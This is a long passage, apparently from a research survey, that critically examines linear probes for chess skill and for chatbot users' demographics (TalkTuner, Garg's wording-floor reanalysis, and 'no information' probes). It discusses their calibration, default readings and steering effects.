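| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in performance are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any disturbance makes a chess player worse. Karvonen reports no comparison with random vectors, although over 98% of the moves remained legal. The gains from a normal start are small, and they are the best results from several vector strengths and choices of layer. But when games began with random moves, the 16-layer model won 2.6 times as often with the vector as without it, which disturbance alone wouldn't cause.

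*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post on these experiments, attributes the result to the model imitating bad players. Strong players do not open with nonsensical moves, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves to follow. Consistent with this, the skill probe labelled White as low-skilled in 99.4% of 4,000 games with such openings.

These games contain strong evidence of bad play, so a confident reading is reasonable, even though a figure of 99.4% for one group resembles collapse. The higher win rates also suggest that the model was predicting weak moves. The figure is a share of labels, so it doesn't show whether the probe typically gave a probability of 60% or 99.9%. There is also no true rate to compare it with, since no human population plays 20 random moves and then tries to win.

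Karvonen also built skill vectors from the probe's weights, which worked slightly less well. With these vectors, the larger model's win rate after random moves was 42.2%, and the smaller model's was 24.7%.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later added the missing comparison with random vectors. It studied Maia-2, a model that takes a rating as input and predicts the moves of human chess players at that rating. The study used positions in which the model blunders when given a low rating and chooses the best move when given a high one. At ratings below 1200, the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Random steering raised this to 16.3%, and strengthening internal features linked to the relevant chess ideas raised it to 42.7%.

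Jiao and colleagues also trained probes for 172 facts about the position, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was given. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 82.8%. The activations apparently still encoded threats when the model was predicting a weak player's moves. This supports Karvonen's explanation that poor play after random openings reflected an estimate of the player's skill more than a lack of ability.

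### The opening position as a test with no evidence

Before the first move, a transcript contains only a semicolon, which marks a new game, and the characters "1.". These are the same in every game, so the likelihood ratio between any two player ratings is exactly 1, and the correct reading for a probe is the base rate in the population of games. Neutral chat messages aren't guaranteed to be this uninformative about their writers.

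That population is known too, since Karvonen published the data. The average rating in the model's training games is 1,690, so a probe that estimates the rating should start there. The two-class probe should start at 50%, because its classes are equal in size. If the question is where a random player falls among all six parts, the answer is a 1 in 6 chance of the lowest, a 1 in 6 chance of the highest and a 4 in 6 chance of something between. The typical player belongs to neither of the probe's classes, and the probe has no way to say so. (These shares hold for the probe's own games. Karvonen left out short ones, so they may be slightly off for the model's training data.)

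Karvonen has published no probe readings from the opening position or the early turns. The project's first blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), explains that the probe started at move 25 because predicting skill early in the game would be extremely difficult. That choice is sensible for measuring accuracy, but the early turns are the useful ones for measuring the skill level the model assumes by default.

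The nearest published evidence comes from a network trained directly on ratings. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, used 1.2 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1514. Their network estimates both players' ratings after every move, with an average error of 182 points, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating. In one very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network's final estimates were 1459 and 1460.

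Those estimates are about 1,500 and 1,700 points too low, but they are close to what the network should output if it finds nothing informative in the moves. Players that strong are extremely rare in the data, so an estimate near the average is badly wrong for them but about right for most people. The network's mistake was failing to detect the evidence of skill that 25 moves by two such players surely contained. The example still doesn't cleanly show what the network estimates without evidence, because part of it processes the game in both directions, and even its estimate after the first move may depend on later ones.

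Karvonen's probe would be easy to run at the opening, but its output would be hard to interpret. The probe is a table of 512 × 2 weights with no intercept. It computes one score for low skill and one for high skill, and converts the difference into a probability. It outputs 50% only if the two scores are equal, and training on turns 25 to 35 doesn't make them equal at turn 1, where the activations may be quite different. The probe could therefore output 90% "high skill" at turn 1 only because the activations there differ from those it was trained on.

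Training a new probe at the opening wouldn't help, because every game has the same activations there. The best the probe can do is output the proportion of strong players in its training set, regardless of the player strength the model predicts.

Researchers could learn more from the next few turns by training a probe at each one and plotting its readings for an equal mix of strong and weak players. If the probes are calibrated, the average reading will stay at 50% while individual readings spread towards 0 and 100% over successive turns. Readings already far apart after two or three ordinary moves would suggest that the probes are overconfident.

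The model's default estimate of a player's skill should show in its prediction of the first move. Suppose that 70% of games in the lowest sixth by skill begin with the king's pawn, 50% in the highest sixth, and 60% in between. The overall share is then 60%, and a model with a calibrated default should give that move a 60% probability. A default skewed toward strong players would bring the prediction nearer 50%. A prediction of 60% would not prove that the model represents skill before the first move, because it could have learned only how often each opening occurs. But a prediction of 50% would reveal a skewed default without any probe.

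## The TalkTuner probes for a chatbot's user

In 2024, Chen and colleagues probed a model for attributes of the person chatting with it, rather than attributes of a text's author. They built their probes into TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows the probes' readings of the user and lets the user change them. Most later studies of user probes copy their data, groups or method. For example, *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* uses the same four age groups for probes on a much smaller model.

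The project began in 2023, when the Harvard computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, apparently by default. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. Viégas told her colleague Martin Wattenberg, and they began to wonder whether the chatbot had an internal model of gender.

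The masculine grammar is weak evidence that ChatGPT had an estimate of the user's gender. Many Portuguese adjectives change with the gender of the person they describe, and writers conventionally use the masculine when they don't know that person's gender. The suit is harder to explain by grammar, but it came from a single answer. The researchers needed access to a chatbot's activations to find out whether it contains an estimate of its user's gender, so they studied the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B instead of ChatGPT.

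### Role-played users

ChatGPT and LLaMa2Chat played the users in Chen and colleagues' conversations. The researchers combined the two models' conversations for age, gender and socioeconomic status, but used only ChatGPT's conversations for education.

Age has four groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). Education has three (some schooling, high school, and college or more), as does socioeconomic status (lower, middle and upper). Gender has two because Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary group after finding numerous problems in both the conversations and the resulting probes. According to Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, one problem was that non-binary identity was conflated with sexual orientation. A probe trained on such conversations would have learned to detect mentions of sexuality and classify them as gender. The conversations for the other groups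 came from the same kind of role-play, so they may contain stereotypes too, perhaps less obvious ones.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to check that the conversations were consistent with their labels. This kind of check can catch a user who is labeled as a child but writes like an adult. But GPT-4 can match a label reliably only if the conversation contains cues to the attribute, so the check favors conversations with many cues. If a role-played woman asked only about train times, as a real woman might, her conversation would look like a failure.

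### Reading probes and control probes

Chen and colleagues trained two probes for each group. The reading probe, used to display the user's attributes, takes activations after the appended text "I think the [attribute] of this user is". The control probe, used to steer the model, takes activations at the end of the user's message.

Both kinds did well on held-out conversations. The control probes' accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and the reading probes scored slightly higher:

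| Attribute | Accuracy from guessing among equal groups | Reading probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 |

Gender has the lowest score, although it is the only attribute with just two possible answers. This is likely because role-played children and pensioners bring up school and retirement, while many ordinary requests can be made without revealing gender.

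The gender score also gives a rough idea of how many conversations had no usable cue. The researchers held out 480 gender conversations, so an accuracy of 0.94 means about 29 errors. Suppose the probe classified every conversation with a cue correctly, and those without one came equally from men and women. The probe would get half of the conversations without a cue wrong, so there could be about 58 of them, or 12%. At the same share, the training set would contain only about 230 such conversations out of 1,920.

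There could be many more neutral conversations if most of them came from one gender. In the earlier example, 80% of the men's conversations and 5% of the women's contained no gendered cue. A probe that labelled all of these "male" would be wrong only about that 5% of the women's conversations, so its overall accuracy would be 97.5%. The published accuracy is therefore compatible with a training set that leads the probe to label conversations without gendered cues as male.

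The held-out conversations came from the same two models as the training conversations, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the probes work on real people's writing. The scores also don't show that the probes depend on anything the chatbot inferred about its user, because Garg found that the wording of the conversations alone is enough to get nearly the same scores.

The appended sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", may also distort default readings. It presupposes an opinion, and the most natural next word is "male" or "female", so it may push the activations towards one of the two even if the model's state before an ordinary reply favours neither. Running both probes on the same neutral messages would help to test this. If only the reading probe gave a strong male reading, that would suggest the appended sentence was the cause, though the probes have separate intercepts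 and could also be miscalibrated in different ways.

### Steering the replies

A question about flights to Hawaii shows how much steering with these probes can matter to a user. The chatbot offered direct flights when the model was steered towards an upper-class user, but not when it was steered towards a lower-class one. A traveller with little money might never learn that a direct flight existed, and would have no reason to suspect that anyone else got a different answer.

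LLaMa2Chat also recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers steered it more strongly towards "upper class". Random damage to the activations might make the recommendations worse, but there is no reason to expect it to make them steadily more expensive, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the chatbot's answers. It is less certain that the direction works through an estimate of the user, because a direction that meant only "luxury" would raise the prices too. One way to check would be to steer the model while the user shops for someone else, such as a student daughter looking for her first flat.

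In the gender steering test, GPT-4's score was higher with control probes than with reading probes (93% against 80%), but that is a difference of only four of the 30 pairs of replies, which could easily be chance. As further support, the project page points to a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, which found the same mismatch in a chatbot's representations of its own states: the most accurate probes were not the best for control. The mismatch may arise because a reading probe picks up the model's preparation to write the word "male", which matters at the end of the appended sentence but not in a packing list.

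Even a perfect score on this test would not show which gender the model assumes by default, because GPT-4 compared only a reply steered towards "male" with one steered towards "female". Adding the chatbot's unsteered reply to the comparison would measure the default through its behaviour, without relying on a probe's intercept. If the model assumes that an unidentified user is a man, its unsteered answers to neutral questions should resemble the male version more often than the female one, and steering towards "male" should change them less than steering towards "female".

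### The dashboard and "unknown"

TalkTuner shows the readings as confidence scores for each group and updates them during the conversation. A user who disagrees with them can use a control to strengthen a group, such as "male", and have the chatbot answer again. In the project page's example, the new answer recommends more masculine clothing.

Before the conversation starts, the dashboard shows "unknown". This must be a placeholder set by the interface, because none of the probes has an "unknown" class and TalkTuner calculates their scores only after each turn of conversation.

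A threshold on the readings could matter only later, for example by keeping "unknown" on the screen while all four age readings are low. Weaver's description suggests that the dashboard names a group sooner. She writes that even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age reading from child to adolescent or adult. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows a named age group following a greeting, which is about as neutral as real users' messages get.

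Some classifiers estimate how much evidence a text provides. In evidential learning, for example, the classifier outputs an amount of support for each group, and a small total indicates high uncertainty. Chen and colleagues instead trained their probes with an ordinary logistic loss, which rewards high confidence on texts whose labels are easy to predict, as they were for most of the role-played conversations.

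The placeholder could also mislead a user. If someone asks about the boiling point of water and the display changes from "unknown" to "male", it may only have replaced the placeholder with the probe's default, but the user would naturally conclude that something in the question sounded masculine. The replicated probes in *What gives you away* read a neutral question as 94% male, so every user of a dashboard built on them would see roughly this change. Showing the default reading from the start would make clear how far each message had moved the estimate.

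### Nineteen real users

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people, whom Weaver describes as students. The readings became more accurate as the conversations progressed. After six turns, they were right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education, excluding socioeconomic status. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate.

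For a group of students, though, 78% is not a high score. If all 19 counted as adults with a college education, fixed answers of "adult" and "college or more" would be right for everyone. A fixed answer for gender would be right for about half of them, making the average across the three attributes 83%. This is not a fair baseline, because the probes had no information that every user was a student. But since fixed answers could score this high, the rise in accuracy over the conversation is better evidence than the final figure that the probes were picking up cues from real people.

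Accuracy over all turns also differed by gender, at 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Defaulting to "male" on messages with no cues would produce a gap in this direction, because that reading is right for every man and wrong for every woman. A comment under *What gives you away* makes this connection, stating that Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry as the replicated probes showed, even in longer conversations.

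The gap seems too small for a default as strong as 94%. If the two figures describe the gender reading alone, the probe labelled men "male" 70.4% of the time and women "male" 41.4% of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, about 56% of all readings would then be "male", which is a slight lean. A strong default could still produce this result if most messages contained enough cues to override it.

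If the figures are averages over several attributes, as the 78% is, they are even weaker evidence about gender, because the 11.8-point gap could come from age or education. If the average covers three attributes and gender accounts for the whole gap, the gender reading would have to be about 35 points more accurate for men than for women.

The gap could also be due to chance. Successive readings of one conversation are closely related, so the sample is effectively 19 people rather than the much larger number of turns. Suppose accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible when some people reveal far more than others. The standard error of the difference would then be about 14 points with nine people in one group and ten in the other, which is larger than the gap.

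A probe that doesn't default to either gender could also produce the gap. If the men in the study gave stronger cues than the women, or cues closer to those of the role-played men, the probe would classify the men more accurately. Researchers could test for a male default by checking the probe's gender reading after each participant's first message, using only messages with no obvious gender cue. A male default would make most of those readings "male" for both men and women.

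One man in the study received suggestions for dresses, the reverse of what happened to Viégas, who asked much the same kind of question and was told to wear a suit. The chatbot had apparently represented the man as a woman, so its estimates did not always fall on the male side. It could still have a male default, because a question about what to wear may be a cue. If women ask such questions more often in the role-played conversations or in LLaMa2Chat's training text, a man who asks one will move the estimate towards "female" from wherever it started.

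The participants used the dashboard to look for bias themselves. Some noticed that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed replies when it represented the user as a woman, and discoveries like this often reduced their trust in it. Their trust also depended on whether the dashboard's readings about them were correct. A badly calibrated probe could therefore mislead users about what the model had inferred about them, and make them trust it too much or too little.

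### Does the estimate carry the effect?

In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several open chatbots. They asked whether cues about a user change a chatbot's replies through its internal estimate of that user, or whether the words of the message affect the reply directly. In the second case, someone who mentions a yacht might get expensive suggestions only because the conversation already contains luxury goods.

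Causal mediation analysis is a method for separating such routes. Let x₀ be a conversation without a statement about the user's wealth and x₁ the same conversation with one. M(x) is the chatbot's internal representation of the user for conversation x, and Y is some feature of the reply, such as the price of a recommended hotel. The total effect of the statement is:

Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The indirect effect is the part that travels through the representation. To measure it, a researcher keeps the original conversation but gives the representation the value it would have had with the statement:

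Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

Suppose the chatbot normally recommends a hotel at $150 a night, and telling it "I am wealthy" raises this to $400, a total effect of $250. If changing only the representation raises the price to $350, the indirect effect is $200, or 80% of the total.

Chen and colleagues measured each half of this route. For the first half, they used probes to test how a user's attributes affect the activations. ChatGPT and LLaMa again role-played the conversations, and linear probes could again separate the groups. Without further training, the gender probes were 89.5% accurate on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender.

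This is the strongest result so far for probes trained on invented users, because it involves real people. Its strength depends on the share of men in the sample. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts that Lauscher and colleagues used, so always answering "male" would be 79% accurate. On a sample like that, a probe with 89.5% accuracy would make half as many errors as a constant answer. On a balanced sample, it would make just over a fifth as many. A Reddit comment can also reveal much more than a request for a recipe, particularly if it contains the statement of gender that supplied the label.

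The researchers edited the chatbot's representation of the user with a probe's weight vector and compared the replies to 120 user requests. The replies changed greatly. In every model they tested, the edits had the same effect as stating the information about the user in the conversation. They conclude that the representation plays a causal role in how chatbots respond.

Comparing steering with an explicit statement improves on the first study, which compared steered replies only with each other. It links the direction in the activations to something a user could say. If steering towards "upper class" only introduced luxury goods into the conversation, its effects would probably differ from those of "I am wealthy" on at least some of 120 varied requests.

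A match in size alone would be less convincing, because the researchers choose the steering strength. They again found that prices rose steadily as they increased it, so some strength will usually produce the same price as the statement "I am wealthy". A stricter test would set the strength in advance to move the activations exactly as far as the statement does, then compare the replies.

Steering also shows that changing the representation is sufficient to change the reply, but not that the statement's effect depends on the representation. A researcher could test that by leaving "I am wealthy" in the conversation and holding the representation at its original value, M(x₀). If the effect depends on the representation, the price in the hotel example should fall most of the way back to $150. If the price stayed near $400, the statement would be affecting the reply in another way, and correcting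 the user's class on a dashboard might not change the recommendations much.

In the follow-up, the researchers also traced readings to individual words by removing one word at a time from the user's message and recording how much the probe's prediction changed. If deleting "husband" lowers the female reading from 90% to 60%, for example, the word accounts for 30 points. The remaining 60% could come from other words or from the default. This method can't always distinguish the two, because when two words carry the same information, removing either one may barely change the prediction.

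Removing any word from a neutral message should barely change the reading, whether it is 50% or 94%. The word scores would all be close to zero, so they would not show the default. Mediation analysis has the same limit because it measures each effect as a difference between two versions of a conversation. If a chatbot treats every user as slightly more male than the evidence warrants, that bias is present in both versions and cancels out.

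## How much of the TalkTuner accuracy comes from wording alone

The TalkTuner reading probes put 94% to 98% of role-played users in the right group. In October 2026, Garg found that a simple classifier did about as well without a language model, using only the words and letters of the conversations.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a limited description of the input allows, and the researcher chooses that description to suit the question. The ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, so it is the most that a probe could gain from anything the model adds to the limited description. The normalised score U is the share of the headroom that the probe covers:

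U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For user attributes, the limited description consists of weighted counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four letters. In principle, these counts hold the same information as the text, but the classifier has to learn what each word implies from a few thousand training conversations. If only one user mentions her hen party, the classifier can't learn that hen parties are usually for women, but a language model has probably encountered them in its training data. Headroom above a wording floor therefore measures what the model adds through knowledge or computation.

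For gender, the reading probe scores 0.94 and the floor is 0.92. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which gives U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. (Garg's own table has 0.27, presumably from unrounded figures.)

On this calculation, the probe covers only a quarter of the headroom. But if 12% of the conversations contain no clue to the user's gender, as estimated earlier, even a perfect reader would score only 0.94, and U would be 1. When the headroom is this small, U can't show whether a probe adds little or everything possible, and Garg recommends comparing the raw scores instead.

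### The reanalysis

Garg used the conversations that Chen and colleagues released, between 2,900 and 4,500 per attribute, and held back 20% for testing. A linear classifier did better than boosted decision trees and a small neural network for every attribute.

| Attribute | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
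| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the floor's interval, and every control probe's accuracy is below the floor. For gender and socioeconomic status, the control probes' shortfall could be due to chance.

Garg took the probe scores from the original paper, so the probes and the word classifier were tested on different conversations. The gender probe's two-point lead equals about 10 of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues held out. A stricter test would give one classifier both the word counts and the activations, and check whether it is more accurate than a classifier given only the word counts. Garg did this for a model trained on the board game Othello. Adding activations to a record of who had placed each disc raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the squares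 were labelled "mine" and "theirs", but not at all when they were labelled "black" and "white".

Retraining the probes on random labels, the control task described earlier, would not have exposed the problem, because a classifier that uses only the words also does far better with real labels than with random ones.

The cues come from the role-played users' turns. When Garg removed the chatbot's replies, the accuracy from wording alone was still between 0.91 and 0.98.

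Garg also trained the word classifier on ChatGPT's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Education could not be tested because the released data include no LLaMa2Chat conversations for it. Garg concludes that the classifier's accuracy comes partly from the generating model's style rather than the attribute.

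That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. Classifiers trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations scored 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, and training on texts from a different source lowered those scores by 5 and 7 points. For gender, it lowered the score by only 1 point, from 0.77 to 0.76. Most of the gender drop seems to come from the test conversations, because male and female users are harder to tell apart by wording in LLaMa2Chat's conversations than in ChatGPT's, where the floor was 0.95. A smaller training set may also have lowered the scores of the classifier trained only on LLaMa2Chat's conversations.

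These gender conversations would test the probe better than the full set, because they leave 23 points of headroom instead of 8. An accuracy of 0.94 on them alone would be good evidence that the model adds information beyond the wording.

### When a probe beats the wording

Wording alone doesn't explain every probe's accuracy. Garg examined probes that classify statements as true or false, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The published probes scored 0.97 on the translations, while the word classifier was at chance, at 0.49. Wording learned from the comparisons didn't help with the translations, so the probes must have relied on something else.

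Other studies differ on how closely a classifier that sees only the text can match a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On Gemma, a word classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers.

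*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* is the closest template for a better TalkTuner test. Its probes detected whether a prompt presented demographic details as relevant to a decision, and were tested on prompts from a different generator than their training prompts. They reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts. An equivalent TalkTuner test would train the probes on ChatGPT's conversations and test them on LLaMa2Chat's, where they would have to beat 0.76 for gender.

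Chen and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on Reddit comments, where gender probes trained on role-played users were 89.5% accurate for real people. The test lacks only a baseline, which would be the accuracy of a word classifier trained on the same role-played conversations and tested on the same comments. The probes' result would be impressive if that classifier scored 60%, but not if it scored 88%, because wording alone could then account for nearly all of their accuracy. A low score is plausible, since a word classifier trained on synthetic texts in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) did much worse than the probe on other datasets.

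### What the accuracies leave open

Garg says the reanalysis does not show that LLaMa2Chat lacks a model of its user. The role-played users wrote in ways that revealed their attributes, so a probe would score well whether the model represented those attributes or only retained traces of the users' vocabulary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a constant answer and a text-only classifier. Failing this test does not show that the information is absent.

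A control probe can score below the floor set by the word classifier even if the model detected the cues. The classifier takes every word of the conversation as input, whereas the probe gets only one token's activations, which only need to hold what helps the model continue the text.

Scores fall when the conversations weren't written to reveal an attribute. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on real people's chats with language models. The probes' best macro-F1 for two groups of equal size was around 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing.

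### Replies to the objection

Probes tend to become more accurate deeper in the model, but this does not by itself show that the model is inferring anything, because accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only collected words. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, for example, got their best results from layers well past the start. The reading probes use the last token of "I think the gender of this user is". Before the first layer, the activations at that token represent only the word "is", so a probe there can do no better than chance. Information from the rest of the text reaches that token through attention in the layers above.

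A probe's peak accuracy is more informative than how much its accuracy rises across layers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions. A word classifier was 54.6% accurate, and a probe on the initial token embeddings was about the same, at 54.5%. By layer 11, the probe had reached 63.6%, nine points more than the wording could explain. TalkTuner's probes, by contrast, peak at about the accuracy achievable from wording alone.

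The shape of the curve across layers can still show that training matters. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed a small network for signs of memorised text. With random weights, the signal was strongest after the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth. In the trained network, it peaked at the fourth. A similar difference for user attributes would show that the model had learned to carry the relevant information to later layers, though that information could still be only the user's word choice.

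Successful steering is a better reply to the objection that the accuracy comes from wording alone, because word counts cannot explain why adding a direction to the activations makes a chatbot stop offering direct flights. Steering also helps show whether the model uses the information a probe can read, which accuracy does not show. A model may make little use of that information, as in Laubrock's study of AI-written texts.

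However, the steering results support a claim about influence, not about the dashboard's accuracy. The dashboard displays output from the reading probes, while the best steering results come from the control probes, all of which score below the wording floor. Robbani found that accuracy and influence can differ within a single model. The type of demographic identity that the model represented most faithfully had no single layer with a reliable effect on its answers, and the clearest effect was for a type it represented poorly.

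The steering directions also come from the role-played conversations, so they may partly reflect topics associated with a group, such as luxury goods for wealthy users. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, steering and explicit statements had matching effects, which makes it less likely that these topics fully explain the effects of steering. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that confounding variables make such measurements delicate.

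Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes come closest to answering the objection, because they could distinguish the user from other people in the message. Counts of single words can't separate "I'm poor, my neighbour is rich" from "I'm rich, my neighbour is poor", because both contain the same words. Garg's classifier could, since it also counts word pairs, and "I'm poor" occurs in only one of the sentences. Studies that use prompts built from such phrases therefore also need to measure how accurate a classifier can be from wording alone.

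Wording is a much weaker explanation for the probes' success with the pregnant user at the bus stop, because she never states her gender in the form the training prompts used and the man in her story supplies misleading cues. Their success is good evidence that some chat models connect attributes with the right person. But Chen and colleagues trained TalkTuner's probes on different texts and a different model, so this result doesn't show that those probes detect more than wording. They might classify a poor user as upper class because she complains about her rich boss. Testing them on prompts with this kind of misleading cue would settle whether they make such mistakes.

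### Almost no texts without cues

The wording floor also gives a rough estimate of how often the probes were given text without cues. Suppose the word classifier is right whenever a conversation contains a cue and guesses otherwise. With four equal age groups, a guess is wrong three times out of four, so the classifier's 2% error rate means that fewer than 3% of the conversations had no usable cue. The same calculation gives about 5% for education, 6% for socioeconomic status and 16% for gender. These shares would be smaller if the classifier also missed some cues, and larger if the conversations without cues came mostly from one group.

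The age probe's score of 0.98 therefore doesn't measure how it classifies users who give no cue to their age, such as someone asking about the boiling point of water. If the probe labeled all such users as children, it would be right about a quarter of the time on a balanced test set, the same as random guessing, so its overall accuracy would be the same either way.

LLaMa2Chat's gender conversations are the closest to neutral text in the released data. Their floor is 0.77, so as many as 46% of them might contain no cue that a word classifier can use. A histogram of the gender probe's readings on these conversations would show whether the uncertain cases cluster around 50% or near one end. If they cluster near "male", the cause could still be how LLaMa2Chat role-played men and women.

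## Probes with a "no information" class

TalkTuner's probes had to assign every user to a group, and nearly all their training conversations contained cues about the user's group. But in *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which they controlled what the user disclosed, and gave their probes an extra class, "no information", for users who had disclosed nothing.

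### Conversations built from templates

Each conversation opens with an introduction, followed by six rounds in which the user asks for advice about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. The user's turns come from templates such as "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?", and the model under study writes the replies. Neplenbroek and colleagues filled the blanks from a list of 404 items, most of them collected from social science articles. The list links miso soup with Asian users, for example, and beer with men. Some items are only stereotypes, while others reflect the group's actual preferences.

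The introduction either discloses nothing ("unknown") or states the user's group ("explicit"). The topics are neutral, stereotypical of one group, or stereotypical of a different group from the one the user stated:

| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Neutral | 250 |
| Unknown | Stereotyped | 3,000 (250 for each of 12 groups) |
| Explicit | Neutral | 3,250 (250 for each of 13 groups) |
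| Explicit | Clashing | 7,500 (250 for each of 30 combinations) |

The groups cover age (child, teenager, adult, older adult), gender (female, male, non-binary), race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and socioeconomic status (high, low). The researchers found no suitable stereotypes for non-binary users, so the second row has only 12 groups.

Only the 250 conversations in the first row, out of 14,000, can show a default reading. These 250 are very similar because the researchers used only six neutral items, including bread, water and watching movies.

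Three open chat models took part: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

### Forty-two greetings

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their linear probes on only the introductions, each followed by TalkTuner's unfinished sentence about the user. There were 442 introductions for socioeconomic status, 882 for gender, 1,082 for race and 1,282 for age. For every attribute, the "no information" class consisted of the same 42 greetings, such as "Hi" and "Good evening, how are you doing?". All the other introductions stated the user's group, as in "Hi, I'm a teenager."

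In cross-validation, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of each model's layers. The task was easy because the introductions in different folds often differed by only a word or two. A probe could also have recognised the greetings by whether the user had said "I am", without detecting that information was missing.

After a bare greeting, the probes consistently output "no information". This is weak evidence that they can detect uninformative text, because they were trained on those greetings. The neutral questions that follow are a better test because they were not in the training data, and some begin with "I am" without stating a group.

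### Defaults after six neutral rounds

The study reports how often the probe chose each group after stereotyped topics, and how far this differed from neutral conversations. Subtracting one from the other gives the defaults:

| Attribute | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child 100% | Child 90%, no information 10% | No information 99% |
| Gender | Male 61%, female 36% | Male or female under 1% | Male or female under 2% |
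| Race | No information 57%, Black 28%, White 8%, Asian 7% | No information 100% | No information 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Low 77%, high 19% | No information 100% | No information 100% |

These are shares of answers, not probabilities, averaged over the last five layers.

OLMo's probes kept predicting "no information" for every attribute, and Llama's did so for every attribute except age. Gemma's probes moved away from that class for all four attributes, and Neplenbroek and colleagues describe their predictions for attributes other than age as increasingly random. An extra class therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible default on text unlike its training examples. A third class did help Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's truth probes, but its training examples were full statements, which were much closer to the texts the probes had to assign to it.

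### Where "child" comes from

Class proportions in the training data can't explain why two of the age probes settled on "child". Only 280 of the 1,282 introductions for age came from children, compared with 400 from older adults.

The templates may have contributed. A user who writes "I often eat bread, it's my favorite food" sounds like a child, so Gemma and Llama might have inferred that the user was a child, and the probes might have detected that inference. One can test this by looking at how the models answered questions where the user's age matters, such as which games would suit the user or how much sleep the user should get. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked five such indirect questions for each attribute and used keywords to detect which groups the answers mentioned.

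After six neutral rounds, 0.2% of Gemma's answers to the age questions mentioned only children and 5.0% mentioned only adults. When the user had said they were a child, 39% mentioned only children. For Llama, 1.6% of answers after neutral rounds mentioned only children and 14.3% only adults, compared with 59% mentioning only children when the user had said they were a child. If the models had represented the anonymous users as children about as strongly as they represented the self-declared children, their answers should have mentioned children far more often. The "child" default therefore probably comes more from the probes than from the models.

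The probes also drifted towards "child" for some users who had stated another age. After six neutral rounds, OLMo's probe classified 65% of self-declared teenagers as children, and Gemma's classified 27% of self-declared adults as children. Something in these conversations apparently moves the activations towards "child". Repeating the test with neutral items that children rarely bring up, such as tax returns, would show whether the cause is the childlike wording or the length of the conversation.

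### When "no information" is the wrong answer

OLMo's probes often predicted "no information" even when the user had disclosed their group, although its results look the most sensible in the table. After six neutral rounds, the gender probe still predicted "male" for 81% of the users who had introduced themselves as men, but "female" for only 9% of those who had introduced themselves as women. Almost all its other predictions for the women were "no information" or "non-binary".

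OLMo itself had not lost the women's gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word:

surprisal = −log P(word | conversation and unfinished sentence)

They checked which group's name the model gave the highest probability (lowest surprisal) after the unfinished sentence. For the women, it was still "female" or an equivalent term in 99.6% of conversations. The information was available to the model at the position where the probe read its activations, but the probe mostly failed to detect it.

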